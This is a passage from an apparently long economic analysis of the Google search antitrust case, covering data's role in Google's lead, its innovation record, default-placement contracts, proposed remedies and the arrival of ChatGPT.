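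The experiment also used a frozen copy of the search engine, which can't learn from current user behaviour. A version of Glue called Instant Glue uses only the last 24 hours of behaviour, with a delay of about ten minutes. Oard's example is the query "nice pictures" on the day of the terrorist attack in Nice, when people wanted news from the French city, not attractive photographs. An engine could learn this from clicks made just after the attack, but not from the previous year's clicks.

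His most important objection concerns innovation. Google's engineers study queries with poor results to find problems, and they use data on users' behaviour to decide which changes to launch. Taking data away from a finished system doesn't remove the ideas that engineers got from it. An engine that had only ever had Bing's data might never have developed those six components in their present form.

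All these objections imply that data explains more than 2.9 percent of the gap, but none of them establishes how much more. As a hypothetical illustration, if the true gap were half as large and the true effect of data three times as large, data would explain 17 percent of the gap. The answer therefore depends heavily on things that nobody measured. Fox also found a larger effect on rare queries, where one would expect an engine with few users to struggle.

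Allcott and colleagues approached the question from Bing's side. They took 43,991 queries for which Bing had no record in the previous year and tracked how often people clicked the top result as searches accumulated. Clicks can change for other reasons, such as a news story going stale, so they counted only changes that came from Bing putting a different page at the top. The click rate after n searches was

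r(n) = α + β(n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ)

where α is the starting rate, β = 0.0056 and θ = 0.946. If θ were exactly 1, the curve would be logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of the data would add the same amount. The estimate is close to that, with each doubling adding about half a percentage point. Going from one search to 5,000 raises the click rate by 6.1 points.

Other studies have also found that more data helps, but that each extra search adds less. Allcott and his co-authors report that a 2023 study by Schaefer and Sapi found a gain of 3 to 5 points over the same range. A 2017 study by He and colleagues found that going from 300 searches to 1,900 added about 2 points, compared with 1.5 in the Bing estimate. More data could still matter, because nearly 39 percent of Bing's searches are for queries that it sees fewer than 100 times a year.

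If Bing had Google's data, its click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. In the simulation, sharing the data leaves Google's desktop share at 88.9 percent, and the average user gains one cent a year. Even if everyone paid attention and knew both engines, sharing the data would cut Google's share by only a tenth of a point. Reversing Bing's results lowered its click rate by 15 points and its share by 3.4 points, so a 1.3-point rise in its click rate should add about 0.3 points of share, and only from people who already know what Bing is like.

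The economists call this analysis speculative, and it has some of the same gaps as Fox's experiment. They measured only the choice of top link and held Bing's algorithms fixed, so they couldn't capture new ideas that engineers might have got from the data. The court's remedy is also broader than the one they simulated, because it includes some of Google's index and lets competitors license Google's search results. Their finding is good evidence that sharing click data won't quickly shift users to rivals, but weaker evidence on whether rivals with more data would build better engines over ten years.

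### Which parts of the lead can economists estimate?

Google leads Bing by about 78 percentage points on desktop, and the simulation based on the field experiment suggests that it would lead by 52 if everyone paid attention and knew both engines. Defaults and unfamiliarity would then account for roughly a third of the lead, and a real preference for Google for the other two thirds. The one-third share could be too high, because people who join survey panels may be easier to sway with small payments than most people. But two weeks is a short trial compared with years of using Google, and the economists found that exposing people to Bing has a stronger effect if learning takes longer than that.

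No equally good estimate exists for phones, where Google's share is about 95 percent. Allcott and his co-authors couldn't run parts of their experiment on phones, and they suspect that changing a default may be harder on them. The European and Russian results differ too much to give a single estimate for the United States.

Economists also can't separate how much of the two thirds comes from the work of Google's engineers and how much from its scale. Fox's 2.9 percent comes closest to an estimate, but it covers only part of the effect of data. A more complete estimate would require knowing how good Bing would be today if it had had as many users as Google for ten years, along with the money and engineers those users would have brought. Google had won most of its share by 2009, before the conduct at issue, so better results probably explain much of how it got ahead. They explain less fully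 why nobody caught up afterwards, because by then a rival's quality depended partly on how many users it could reach.

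## Did Google stop improving search before chatbots arrived?

Google had won most of its share by 2009 and still held about nine tenths of American searches in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If a firm without serious rivals stops improving, that should be visible in those thirteen years. Google rebuilt much of its ranking system during that period, and its parent company spent more on research every year. But Google also let its index shrink and its results slow down, and the plaintiffs in the search case collected evidence that it worked harder when it faced a threat.

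### Machine learning in the rankings

For most of its history Google ranked pages with formulas that engineers wrote and tuned by hand. The formulas matched the words in a query to the words on a page and added other signals, such as how many sites linked to the page. They did badly when the searcher and the page used different words for the same thing.

RankBrain, which Google introduced in 2015, was the first deep-learning system it used to rank search results. It represents words and phrases as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, so it can treat a query that nobody has typed before like a more familiar one. Google says that about 15 percent of each day's queries are new. In Google's example, a person asks for the title of the consumer at the highest level of a food chain. "Consumer" usually relates to shopping, but RankBrain helps the search engine recognize that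 the person wants to know about apex predators.

The invention that matters most to the rest of this story is the transformer, a new neural network design for processing language that came from researchers at Google. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described it. Earlier models read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. A transformer takes in all the words together and calculates, for each word, how much weight to give every other word. In "the river burst its bank," it can learn to give "river" a large weight when interpreting "bank." A computer can do these calculations for every word at once, so engineers could train much larger models on much more text.

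Google's BERT model, from 2018, applied the design to understanding text. Researchers trained it to fill in hidden words, about 15 percent of its training text, using the words on both sides. In October 2019, Google announced that it had started using BERT in search. Its example was a search about whether a Brazilian traveling to the United States needs a visa. The older system gave too little weight to the word "to" and returned a page for Americans going to Brazil. Google expected BERT to affect one in ten English queries in the United States, and a year later it said it used BERT on almost all English queries.

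Bing was using transformers, a Google invention, in search before Google announced doing so. Microsoft said in November 2019 that it had been using them in Bing since April and ran them on every query. Bing had a fifteenth of Google's American queries, and its small size helped, since an expensive model costs much less to run on fewer queries. Google's Pandu Nayak told the court that the company applied systems like RankBrain only to the last 20 or 30 results in contention, because running them on thousands of pages would cost too much.

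MUM, announced in May 2021, was a larger model that Google trained on text in 75 languages and on images. Google described it as a thousand times more powerful than BERT, but its early uses were narrow, such as recognising more than 800 names for Covid vaccines in over 50 languages. In early 2022 Google said it did not yet use MUM for general ranking.

The transformer, like the transistor, came out of a dominant firm's research laboratory and found many of its uses elsewhere. Google's profits paid for the work, as Schumpeter would have expected. But Google published the design, so the invention alone does not show what Google's search users received.

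### Launches and quality scores

Google's annual count of changes to search rose from more than 3,200 in 2018 to more than 5,000 in 2021. The count includes everything from BERT to small layout adjustments, so it reflects how active the engineers were rather than how much the results improved.

The IS score, Google's 0-to-100 measure of search quality based on human ratings, is closer to what users care about. According to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), Google engineer Eric Lehman testified that a one-point gain is a good goal for a year. Google led Bing by 3.9 points in March 2022, or about four years of progress at that rate.

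The plaintiffs' own economist, Michael Whinston of MIT, told the court that Google scored higher than Bing throughout 2015–2021. Microsoft was improving Bing in those years, so Google would have lost ground if it had stopped improving. But Whinston thought Google could keep its users by being "good enough", meaning better than its rivals, without improving as much as a competitive market would have required.

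Raters' scores also can't show whether search as a whole got better for people. Ryan Moulton, who has worked on Google's rankings for more than 18 years, wrote in May 2025 that people now expect much more from search results while the market for writing web pages "has basically disappeared." The engine could therefore improve every year while users became less satisfied, because they had got used to better results or because there were fewer good pages to find.

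### Research spending and default payments

Alphabet, Google's parent company, increased its research and development spending from $12.3 billion in 2015 to $39.5 billion in 2022, according to its annual reports. Its capital expenditure, mostly on data centres and other infrastructure, rose from about $10 billion to $31.5 billion. Neither figure is for search alone. The research total also covers Android, YouTube, cloud computing, phones, the driverless-car company Waymo and the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Alphabet doesn't break it down by product.

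The court record gives a rough upper limit on what Google spent on engineering for search and its ads in 2021. Google paid distributors $26.3 billion that year, almost four times all its other search-related costs combined, so those other costs came to about $7 billion. They included running the machines and selling the ads as well as engineering. Alphabet spent $31.6 billion on research and development, so the engineers who worked on search and its ads can't have accounted for much more than a fifth of that. Search may still have benefited from a larger share, since Google's central research groups produced the transformer and BERT.

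The plaintiffs argued that the payments showed Google's priorities. In the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2024), they wrote that Google spends several times as much on default placement as on research for search, though the court redacted the exact multiple in the public version. The annual payments are public in the Department of Justice's *Google Search+ Margins* (2023), a table the plaintiffs compiled from Google's internal profit statements.

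| Year | Alphabet's research spending | Share of Alphabet's revenue | Google's payments for search distribution | Share of search ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $12.3 billion | 16.4% | $7.2 billion | 13.7% |
| 2017 | $16.6 billion | 15.0% | $11.2 billion | 15.6% |
| 2019 | $26.0 billion | 16.1% | $17.0 billion | 17.3% |
| 2021 | $31.6 billion | 12.3% | $26.3 billion | 18.0% |

From 2015 to 2021 the payments grew 3.7-fold and Alphabet's research spending grew 2.6-fold, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that Google chose defaults over research. Most of the payments are a share of revenue, so they rise automatically when people search more on iPhones. An engine with twice as many queries has to pay its distributors about twice as much, but it doesn't need twice as many engineers, because one improvement to the ranking system reaches every user.

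The rise from 13.7 to 18 percent in the share of search revenue Google paid to distributors is harder to dismiss. Some of it probably reflects the move to phones, where more queries come through paid defaults. But Google could have offered users more instead of increasing distributors' share.

Whinston also compared research spending with sales and found that Google's ratio was low for a software and computer services company. The comparison depends a lot on the choice of companies. Microsoft, which owns Google's closest search rival, spent 12.3 percent of its revenue on research in its 2021 financial year, the same as Alphabet in 2021, while Meta spent about 21 percent. The ratio also falls when revenue grows faster than research spending, and Alphabet's revenue rose 41 percent in 2021.

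Testimony from Apple suggests that Google was still improving search. Eddy Cue, who negotiated Apple's deal with Google, testified that Google was the best in the world at search and was "investing significant amounts of money" in it, as quoted in Google's *Defendant's Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024). Cue was hardly neutral, since Apple was collecting about $20 billion a year from Google, but he was better placed than most people to compare search engines.

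### A smaller index and slower results

The plaintiffs had more direct evidence about the product. They reported that Google's index shrank in 2017 even though people were searching more. Nayak acknowledged that it had got smaller by 2020 and that this worried some of the company's engineers. A smaller index isn't necessarily worse, because much of the web is spam or copies of other pages, and dropping those doesn't hurt users. But a small index would hurt users who make rare queries, since the only page that answers one may be a page that Google dropped. The engineers' concern suggests that Google was dropping useful pages too.

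The plaintiffs also said that the delay between a query and Google's results rose from 150 milliseconds in 2011 to 650 in 2020, and that Bing was faster on five common queries Google tested. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search and ads at the time of the trial, agreed that the delay had grown significantly. He had turned down a proposal to reduce it by investing in more data centres.

Google knew that users react to delays much shorter than half a second. Jake Brutlag, a Google engineer, reported in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (2009) that delaying results by 100 to 400 milliseconds led people to make 0.2 to 0.6 percent fewer searches. With a 400-millisecond delay, the drop grew from 0.44 percent in the first three weeks to 0.76 percent in the next three.

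Some of the delay probably came from improvements to the results. Neural networks take longer to run than hand-written formulas, and a page with maps, images and live scores takes longer to put together than ten links. Nayak described a similar compromise over user data, which costs money and time to process and adds less and less to quality, so Google stops at what he called a "sweet spot." Any search engine has to make such choices, but Whinston argued that a firm facing a strong rival would accept less delay, because slow results would lose it more users. Neither could say how much of the increase in delay came from the lack of a rival.

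When Google learned in 2017 that Bing was returning results faster, it responded with an effort called Project Folly. This counts against the idea that Google had stopped paying attention to its product, and it suggests that even a rival with a small share can push a dominant firm to improve, at least on something as easy to measure as speed. The project didn't return Google to its 2011 speed, however, since the 650 milliseconds in the plaintiffs' evidence is a figure for 2020.

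Google objected to how the plaintiffs built this part of the case as well as to their conclusions. By its count, they cited more than 450 exhibits that they hadn't asked any witness about at trial, and it argued that they had taken remarks out of context. The objection has some force for stray lines in slide decks, but less for latency and the index, because Google's own executives answered questions about both.

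### Improvements that would have cost Google money

Arrow's replacement effect predicts that a search monopolist will be most reluctant to make changes that reduce what it already earns from ads.

In October 2018 Raghavan, who then ran Google's advertising products, wrote to a finance executive who wanted a more aggressive revenue plan. He said he had met engineers and product managers who wanted to quit because they thought "we pay lip service to the user experience and squeeze out revenue." He agreed at trial that he had written this because he believed it. A few months later Ben Gomes, who ran search, complained that his side of the company was "getting too close to the money" and was neglecting privacy and innovation. These complaints cover about six months at one company, and Gomes's side may have won some of the arguments, but they show that the people responsible for search thought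 revenue targets were competing with quality.

Privacy is the other example. Google kept 18 months of a user's search history by default and offered 3 or 36 months as alternatives, and changing the setting could take as many as ten clicks. In Google's own survey, 74 percent of users wanted it to keep their data for a year or less. A Google executive testified that the company would "never" choose a privacy default based purely on what people say in surveys. Surveys are a poor guide here, because many people who say they value privacy don't switch to DuckDuckGo, which deletes their data. But the plaintiffs also found executives who didn't want to spend time on privacy improvements without evidence that Google was losing users. Google uses the data to improve both its results and its ads, so stronger privacy would have hurt both, and no rival was taking enough users to make the change worthwhile.

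### Go Big in Europe

The best evidence that competition would have made Google improve faster comes from Europe. In July 2018 the European Commission ruled against Google's Android contracts, and from early 2020 Google had to ask people setting up new Android devices which search engine they wanted. Google modelled how much revenue and market share it might lose, and in 2019, before the choice screen took effect, it started a programme called "Go Big in Europe."

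The programme paid for features new to European users, including enhanced sports highlights and more local content. Google spent millions of dollars on it and assigned extra full-time engineers. An internal document described the investments as "above and beyond" its usual work, and the stated aim was to increase the number of daily users. Whinston told the court that "Google is going to run faster if it has more competition," and asked why it would spend this money only when it felt threatened.

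This comes close to a natural experiment, because the same company with the same technology faced a new threat in one region but not another. The extra effort fits Arrow's theory better than Schumpeter's.

This is still only one small episode. Millions of dollars is very little next to search costs of about $7 billion a year. A company can quickly add features like sports highlights and local content to impress people who are about to make a choice, and nothing in the programme compares with BERT. The threat came from a regulator, so Google may have wanted to look good in Brussels as well as keep its users. The writer of a November 2019 email supports that reading by describing "a similar approach to the DOJ suit", with a series of positive stories about innovation released before the American complaint. Google might have done some of this work anyway and merely timed the launches for effect.

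The choice screen reduced Google's European share by less than one percentage point. Go Big in Europe may have helped to keep users on Google, or Google may have reacted to a threat that hardly existed. Either way, the episode shows how Google behaved when it expected to lose users, a loss that the American contracts made less likely.

### What a worse search engine would cost Google

In 2020 Google deliberately made its search results worse to estimate how much revenue it would lose. It estimated that a drop of one IS point, or about a year's progress, would cut search revenue by 0.66 to 0.99 percent. On Google's 2022 search revenue of $162 billion, that would be $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion a year.

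Bing was 3.9 points behind Google. If Google's results had become as bad as Bing's, and each further point had cost as much revenue as the first, Google would have lost between 2.6 and 3.9 percent of its revenue, or about $4.2 billion to $6.3 billion on the 2022 figure. In a market with several equally accessible engines, a leader that gave up its whole quality advantage could expect to lose a far larger share of its revenue.

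Economists often test for monopoly power by asking whether a firm could raise its price without losing many customers. Because search is free, Judge Mehta asked instead whether Google could lower its quality without losing many users. He concluded that changing a product without worrying that users might leave is something "only a firm with monopoly power could do."

People at Google thought outsiders misunderstood the numbers. Nayak had told the court that a half-point is "a pretty significant difference," since Google would lose that much by dropping Wikipedia. On his account, one point is an enormous change, not comparable to a trivial cut in quality. This helps Google argue that its annual progress was substantial, but not that it lacked market power, because the larger the damage to quality, the more surprising it is that Google kept 99 percent of the revenue.

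Moulton's objections, which the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable collected from his posts on X, are more technical. He said that he had set up the experiments himself and that the judge had mistaken big numbers for small ones. By his account, Google's ranking team had shown that it improved the IS score by a large amount and that better ranking brought in many more users. The Justice Department divided one gain by the other, and the plaintiffs used the small-looking ratio to argue that quality hardly mattered.

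He also thought the ratio was too low because both measurements are noisy. Noise in the quality measure weakens any relationship estimated from it. For example, if Google had compared many experiments and half of the variation in their measured IS changes was random error from the raters, the estimated effect of one point would be half the true effect, and the real loss would be 1.3 to 2.0 percent of revenue. The one-half figure is hypothetical because Google hasn't published the error in its estimate, but the direction of the bias is well established.

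His last technical point is that short-term and long-term measures of how much people use a search engine can move in opposite directions. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi et al., 2012) describes a bug at Bing that gave some users very poor results. Those users entered over 10 percent more queries and brought in over 30 percent more revenue each, because they had to search again and clicked on ads when the ordinary links were useless. The short-term figures alone would have made the bug look like an improvement. Brutlag also found that the effect of delay grew over six weeks. An experiment that lasts a few weeks will therefore probably understate the harm bad results do over several years, though nobody outside Google can say by how much.

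If Moulton is right on all these points, the true loss from a one-point drop could be several times what the court believed. But even three times the upper estimate would be about 3 percent of revenue, which is not much for a year's worth of quality. So his criticism does not weaken the finding of monopoly power much.

Google's incentive to improve search depends on how much an improvement earns compared with what it costs. The amount Google loses when its results get worse shows whether users can leave, not whether Google would profit from improving. If a one-point gain in quality earned as much as a one-point loss cost, and the benefit lasted five years, it would bring in $5.4 billion to $8 billion at 2022 revenue. All of Google's search-related costs apart from distribution were about $7 billion in 2021, including the cost of running the existing service. A year's improvement could well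 have paid for itself even with hardly any competition, as Arrow's theory predicts for a safe monopolist.

The lack of a strong rival matters most for projects of middling value. On the experiment's numbers, a project that raised quality by a fifth of a point for one year and cost $400 million would earn Google between $214 million and $321 million, so Google would turn it down. If a strong rival were close enough that each lost point cost 3 percent of revenue, the same project would be worth $972 million and Google would do it. The best projects go ahead with or without a strong rival. A company without one could show a court thousands of launches a year, but the projects it turned down would not appear in any record.

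Moulton called it "particularly Kafka-esque" to treat the experiments Google runs to improve search as proof that it has no reason to improve search. He has a point about the engineers. A strict firewall kept search staff from seeing revenue figures, and he says he never learned what his own experiments showed about ad income. But the firewall didn't cover the whole company. According to a Google document quoted by the plaintiffs, the finance department had estimated in 2019 the extra revenue from a gain of a tenth of an IS point. Elsewhere in the record, the company weighs the cost of improvements against their returns. Engineers who care only about quality can still work under managers who decide how many of them to hire and how many machines they can use.

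### Spam and independent tests

Nearly all the evidence so far came from Google or from people trying to win a lawsuit against it. Independent researchers have also studied search quality, but few have done so for long enough to show a trend.

The information scientist Dirk Lewandowski compared Google and Bing on a representative sample of queries in *Evaluating the Retrieval Effectiveness of Web Search Engines Using a Representative Query Sample* (2015). When people were looking for a particular website, Google put the right one first 95.3 percent of the time and Bing 76.6 percent. When they were looking for information on a subject, Google was only slightly better. This is evidence that Google led on quality in the middle of the period, but a single comparison can't show whether Google was improving.

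The best-known study of decline in search quality is *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024) by Janek Bevendorff and colleagues, computer scientists in Germany. For a year from late 2022, they tracked the results of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for 7,392 queries about product reviews. Most of the reviews in the results carried affiliate links, which pay the writer when a reader buys something, although few product reviews on the web do. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimised for search engines, with more affiliate links and poorer writing. Google's changes to its ranking system reduced the spam until the spammers adapted.

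The study doesn't show that Google got worse, though newspapers often cited it as proof. It began at about the time ChatGPT appeared, so it has no earlier results to compare with, and by its own measure affiliate spam on Google fell somewhat during the year. It also looked at searches for product reviews, which are among the most lucrative and most heavily manipulated on the web. Bing and DuckDuckGo had the same trouble with spam, so Google's lack of competition can't be the whole cause. However, DuckDuckGo gets most of its ordinary links from Bing, so the study effectively compared only two search engines.

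Google's size may also contribute to the problem. Because it handles nine tenths of searches, everyone who wants to manipulate search results works on fooling it. A more divided market would split the spammers' efforts, even if none of the engines tried any harder.

In April 2024 Google said that ranking changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45 percent, but it hasn't published how it measured this. If the figure is roughly right, a lot of bad material had built up that Google was able to remove. Google may have neglected spam while it had no strong rival, or spam may have grown quickly and required new tools, since AI writing had made it much easier to produce by then.

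### The ruling on Google's own innovation

The plaintiffs asked Judge Mehta to find that the exclusive agreements had weakened both Google's and its rivals' incentives to innovate. He accepted the claim about rivals but was "not persuaded" that the agreements had deterred Google from innovating in search, though he treated the hurried launch of its chatbot, Bard, as an exception.

The ruling doesn't contradict his reading of the degradation experiment. A firm that is free to let its product get worse may still improve it, because improvement is profitable or because its engineers care about it. The ruling is also narrower than Google's lawyers sometimes suggest. The plaintiffs had the burden of proof, so Mehta had to decide only if they had shown that the contracts held Google back. He didn't find that Google had innovated as much as it would have with a strong rival, and he didn't need to,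 because the harm to competitors was enough to establish that Google had broken the law. Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, and the plaintiffs' cross-appeal concerns the payments, so this finding will probably stand.

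## Did Google's contracts reduce investment by its rivals?

It makes economic sense that the exclusive agreements could discourage rivals from investing without discouraging Google. An improvement to Google's engine reached nine in ten American searches, whatever its rivals did. The agreements limited how many people a rival could reach, which reduced its reward for making the same improvement.

An improvement costs about as much to develop for a small search engine as for a large one. According to Google's *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026), 28 percent of American queries are made in Safari and Firefox. Suppose Bing, with 6 percent of all queries, became the default in both browsers and kept half of those searches. Its share would rise to about 20 percent, and a change worth $100 million a year to Microsoft at its old share would be worth about $330 million. If the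 change cost $200 million a year, Microsoft would make it only with Bing as the default in both browsers.

The agreements covered about half of American queries, but that share overstates what a rival lost, because many of those users would have chosen Google anyway. The plaintiffs' economist estimated that the defaults kept 33 percent of queries out of reach of even a much stronger rival.

### The companies in the ruling

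Microsoft had put about $100 billion into search, and it told the court it would invest more if it could get distribution on phones, where Bing had 1.3 percent of American queries. Mehta found that Microsoft had held back partly because it had "little to no genuine opportunity for a default distribution deal."

Microsoft spent $100 billion, so it's odd to say it was deterred, though Google pays distributors about that much every four years at the 2021 rate. Microsoft's claims about what it would have spent are also weak evidence, because it benefits from any remedy against Google. Its offer to Apple is better evidence. Microsoft was willing to give Apple all of Bing's advertising revenue from Safari in return for being the default search engine, which makes sense only if it valued the queries for another reason, such as the data they would bring.

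Apple had the means to build a search engine. It had hired Google's head of search and used its own index to answer some queries typed into Safari. In 2012 it had replaced Google Maps with its own maps as an iPhone default, and most users stayed with Apple's version although it was worse. Google's chief executive named Apple as a potential search competitor, according to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). Google employees wrote that the agreement "may be lucrative enough" to keep Apple out, and they discussed marketing money as "a way to mitigate the risk."

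Google's payments to Apple made up 17.5 percent of Apple's operating profit. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, and the *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* uses 36 percent as the current share of Safari search revenue that Google pays Apple. At that rate, Safari searches brought in about $56 billion. If Apple had launched its own search engine, kept 70 percent of those searches and earned half as much from each, it would have taken in about $19 billion. That is less than Google paid it, and Apple would still have had to pay for engineers and data centres. The 70 percent and the half are guesses, but the calculation shows why a company able to build a search engine might decide not to.

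Any payment for the default gives Apple something to lose, so exclusivity isn't the main reason for that result. Mehta's ban on exclusive deals should let Apple try its own engine on some devices and still collect from Google on the others. But Apple would lose Google's payment for each search it moved to its own engine.

Neeva was a start-up whose co-founder, Sridhar Ramaswamy, had run Google's advertising business. It built its own search engine and added generative AI, then closed the engine in 2023. Mehta found that it failed mainly because it couldn't reach users. Neeva also sold subscriptions while Google's search was free, so distribution may not have been its only problem.

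Venture capitalists stayed away from general search, which the ruling describes as a "no fly zone" for their money. But investors had good reasons to avoid search even without the contracts, since a new engine needs a vast index and has to compete with a very good free product. The lack of investment is more convincing evidence alongside Neeva's failure, because Neeva got funding and built an engine but still couldn't reach users.

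Mehta rejected the plaintiffs' claim that Google's agreements with phone makers and carriers had held back Branch, a company that made software for searching inside phone apps. Branch searched apps, not the whole web, so it was at most a distant threat to a general search engine. The rejection suggests that Mehta didn't simply accept what disappointed competitors told him.

The evidence from smaller engines is mixed. DuckDuckGo (2026) told the appeals court that the contracts had made it harder to distribute its privacy-focused engine. It had talked to browser makers about becoming the default in private browsing, which Google's agreements didn't allow. Google replies that Apple never seriously considered this, because DuckDuckGo gets its results from Bing and Apple thought Bing's were worse. Brave, a browser company, built an independent engine while the contracts were in force, so the contracts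 didn't make entry impossible. The Justice Department answers that Brave is no threat to Google.

Private browsing matters more than its share of searches suggests. A weaker engine is unlikely to become the default on every iPhone, but it might win one browsing mode or product line and use the queries to improve. Google refused Apple's 2009 request for more freedom partly because Apple might then have used Google for only some locations and products. The contracts ruled out the small deals that a rival could most plausibly have won.

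### Why a monopolist can outbid an entrant

The economists' brief, filed on 4 August 2026, has eight signatories, including Monika Schnitzer, who co-wrote the study of the Bell breakup. They argue that banning exclusivity will change little as long as Google is allowed to pay for defaults, because it can buy each one separately. Their argument applies the pre-emption effect to distribution.

Suppose a search engine without rivals earns a profit of 100 a year. If a rival won an important default, the two engines would compete for advertisers, and total profit would fall to 80, with 50 for the leader and 30 for the rival. The rival would pay up to 30 for the default. The leader would lose 50 if the rival got it, so it would pay up to 50. It can win with a bid of 31 and keep 69. The leader can outbid the rival because competition would lower advertisers' prices and cut total profit by 20.

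The advantage grows each round, because a rival that gets no queries falls further behind and may be able to bid only 25 next time.

Google's lawyers stress that the plaintiffs conceded the payments were profitable, and argue that Google therefore wasn't overpaying to drive rivals out. Profitability is weak evidence either way, because the leader in the example also profits when it pays 31 to protect 50, and so would a firm that won by having a better engine.

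The economists write that monopoly profit is "always larger than competitive profit," which is true if the rival offers much the same product. But suppose the rival's engine is different enough to attract new searches and new advertisers. A leader that earns 100 as a monopolist might then earn 60 under competition, and the rival 55. The leader would bid up to 40 to keep its monopoly, and the rival could bid up to 55 and win. The economists' assumption fits a search engine much like Google, such as Bing, better than one that does something Google doesn't. The record is close to their prediction, since a rival displaced Google from a default only once in 22 years, when Yahoo won Firefox in 2014.

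But that record also fits a simpler explanation, that Google earns more from each search. Suppose Google makes $10 from every thousand Safari searches and shares 36 percent, so Apple gets $3.60. If Apple switched to Bing, half of those searches might go back to Google through routes that pay Apple nothing. Even if Microsoft gave Apple all the revenue from the other half, Apple would get less than before unless Bing earned at least $7.20 per thousand searches. Apple's Eddy Cue told the court that there was no price at which Bing would be the better deal, and Apple thought Bing was "horrible at monetizing advertising."

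On those numbers, Google would win the auction even if it had no monopoly profit to protect. But the contracts themselves affect earnings per search, because an engine with more users attracts more advertisers, who bid against one another and push up what each search earns. Nobody has measured how much of Bing's disadvantage came from Microsoft's engineering and how much from its lack of users, so the history of the Apple default can't show which explanation is right.

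### Pay for Half

The economists think the payment ban the plaintiffs want would work, but they propose a milder alternative called "Pay for Half." Several of them had described it in a June 2026 paper for the Tobin Center for Economic Policy at Yale, more than six months after the final judgment, so Mehta did not consider it in his decision.

Under the proposal, Google could pay each phone or computer maker for default status on at most half of its devices. Google couldn't bid for the other half, so a rival would no longer have to outbid it there. The economists chose half because they assume that at least one more competitor of about Google's size would have entered without the unlawful contracts. They admit that economics can't predict how many would have entered, and they say a court could set the limit at 25 percent to leave room for more.

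Google could try to get around the limit by doubling the revenue share it pays on the permitted half, from 36 to 72 percent, in return for a tacit agreement that the maker would make Google the default on the other half for free. The proposal therefore caps the share at 40 percent. Google could also try to take the half whose owners are worth most to advertisers, so the maker would have to assign defaults to devices at random. Independent browsers would be exempt, which addresses Mehta's worry about companies that depend on Google's money.

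The technical committee that already oversees the judgment would check the contracts, the payments and how many people use each engine. It would also watch for Google prompting people to switch or making its rivals' products work badly.

As a rough estimate based on 2022 figures, if Google could pay Apple 40 percent on half of the $56 billion in revenue, Apple would get about $11 billion instead of $20 billion. A rival that earned half as much as Google did on the other devices would take in about $14 billion and would have to give Apple 64 percent of that to make up the difference. Apple would probably lose some money at first, though much less than under a full ban.

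Apple may not accept Pay for Half, which would put different search engines on identical phones at random. Cue testified that Apple chose to use one default on all its devices, asking "why would we give an inferior experience on a Mac versus a phone." Mehta also thought that Apple and Mozilla would probably keep Google as the default without payment, to avoid alienating their customers. If Apple did that, Google would save about $9 billion a year and rivals would gain nothing. The economists are counting on device makers not to turn down that much money from someone else.

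Some users would also be worse off in the short run. Allcott and his co-authors estimated that making Bing the default on every desktop browser would cost the average user $73 a year, so doing it on half of computers might cost about half as much. The economists' brief does not include an estimate of this loss. The loss would be worthwhile if the new defaults led to much better search engines, but the size of that gain is the least certain part of the argument.

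### Google's replies and the Justice Department's answers

Google argues that its rivals have "no one but themselves to blame." Mehta found that Microsoft was slow to notice the move to phones and never caught up. Google says Microsoft fell so far behind that it made a sensible business choice not to "throw good money after bad," and that this was not Google's fault.

The Justice Department answered in October 2026 that the court held Google liable for keeping Microsoft from catching up, not for Microsoft's mistakes. Google did this by closing off the best route to users and giving Microsoft less reason to invest, the department said. Microsoft may have fallen behind through its own mistakes and stayed behind because of Google's conduct. Google had also held the Safari default since 2005, two years before the first iPhone, so even a more alert Microsoft would have found the most valuable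 position on that phone taken.

Google also relies on the lack of any finding that Apple or Mozilla would have chosen a rival without the contracts. Since returning to Google, Mozilla has tested other default search engines in Firefox, and a substantial number of users switched away from them within days.

The Justice Department replies that it doesn't have to show that distributors would have picked rivals the contracts had already weakened, because "the hamstringing is enough by itself." It points out that a monopolist could destroy its competitors' servers without stopping any customer from accepting the best remaining offer. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which supports the plaintiffs on this point, adds that Google's standard leaves out the harm done when entry and investment never happen.

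Apple's preference for Google in 2016 or 2021 can't show what it would have preferred if Bing had spent the previous ten years with more users. But this also means that the finding about investment rests on a judgment about incentives, with little direct evidence that any particular engine would have become good enough to win. Whether that is enough in court depends on the legal test, and the size of the lost investment is hard to estimate under any test.

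On Apple, Google says the ruling would cast suspicion on every supplier that makes a generous offer, because any company that buys something has less reason to make it, and a better offer weakens that reason further. Google calls it a "perverse result" for a better offer to be more unlawful. The Justice Department relies on *FTC v. Actavis*, a 2013 Supreme Court case about a drug company that paid makers of cheaper copies to delay selling them. The court held that a large, unexplained payment to keep a rival out can break antitrust law. The department adds that a company can defend such payments by giving a legitimate reason for them, and that Google hasn't appealed Mehta's rejection of its reasons.

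The comparison with *Actavis* is loose. The drug makers in that case agreed on when generic copies would go on sale, while Mehta found that Google's payments made it unattractive for Apple to build a search engine. Google also got searches in return for its money. The department's strongest evidence is Google's internal discussions of Apple as a potential competitor, in which Google treated the payments as protection as well as a price for traffic.

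The plaintiffs have few other documents of that kind, and the Justice Department blames Google for this. For years after it received a legal notice to preserve evidence, Google failed to keep employees' chat messages. It also told staff to avoid terms such as "market share" and "scale." Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback," and he thought these habits helped explain why the case had so few openly anticompetitive messages. The gaps in the record make it harder to say whether Google set its payments to keep rivals from investing or only to win traffic.

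## What did Google's response to AI chatbots show?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. Google had faced only one distant rival in search for more than a decade, and now millions of people were taking their questions elsewhere. The episode is an imperfect test of whether competition makes a monopolist innovate more, because every technology company learned at the same time how popular a language model could be. Any increase in Google's effort could therefore be a response to the competition, the technology, or both.

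### The chatbots Google didn't release

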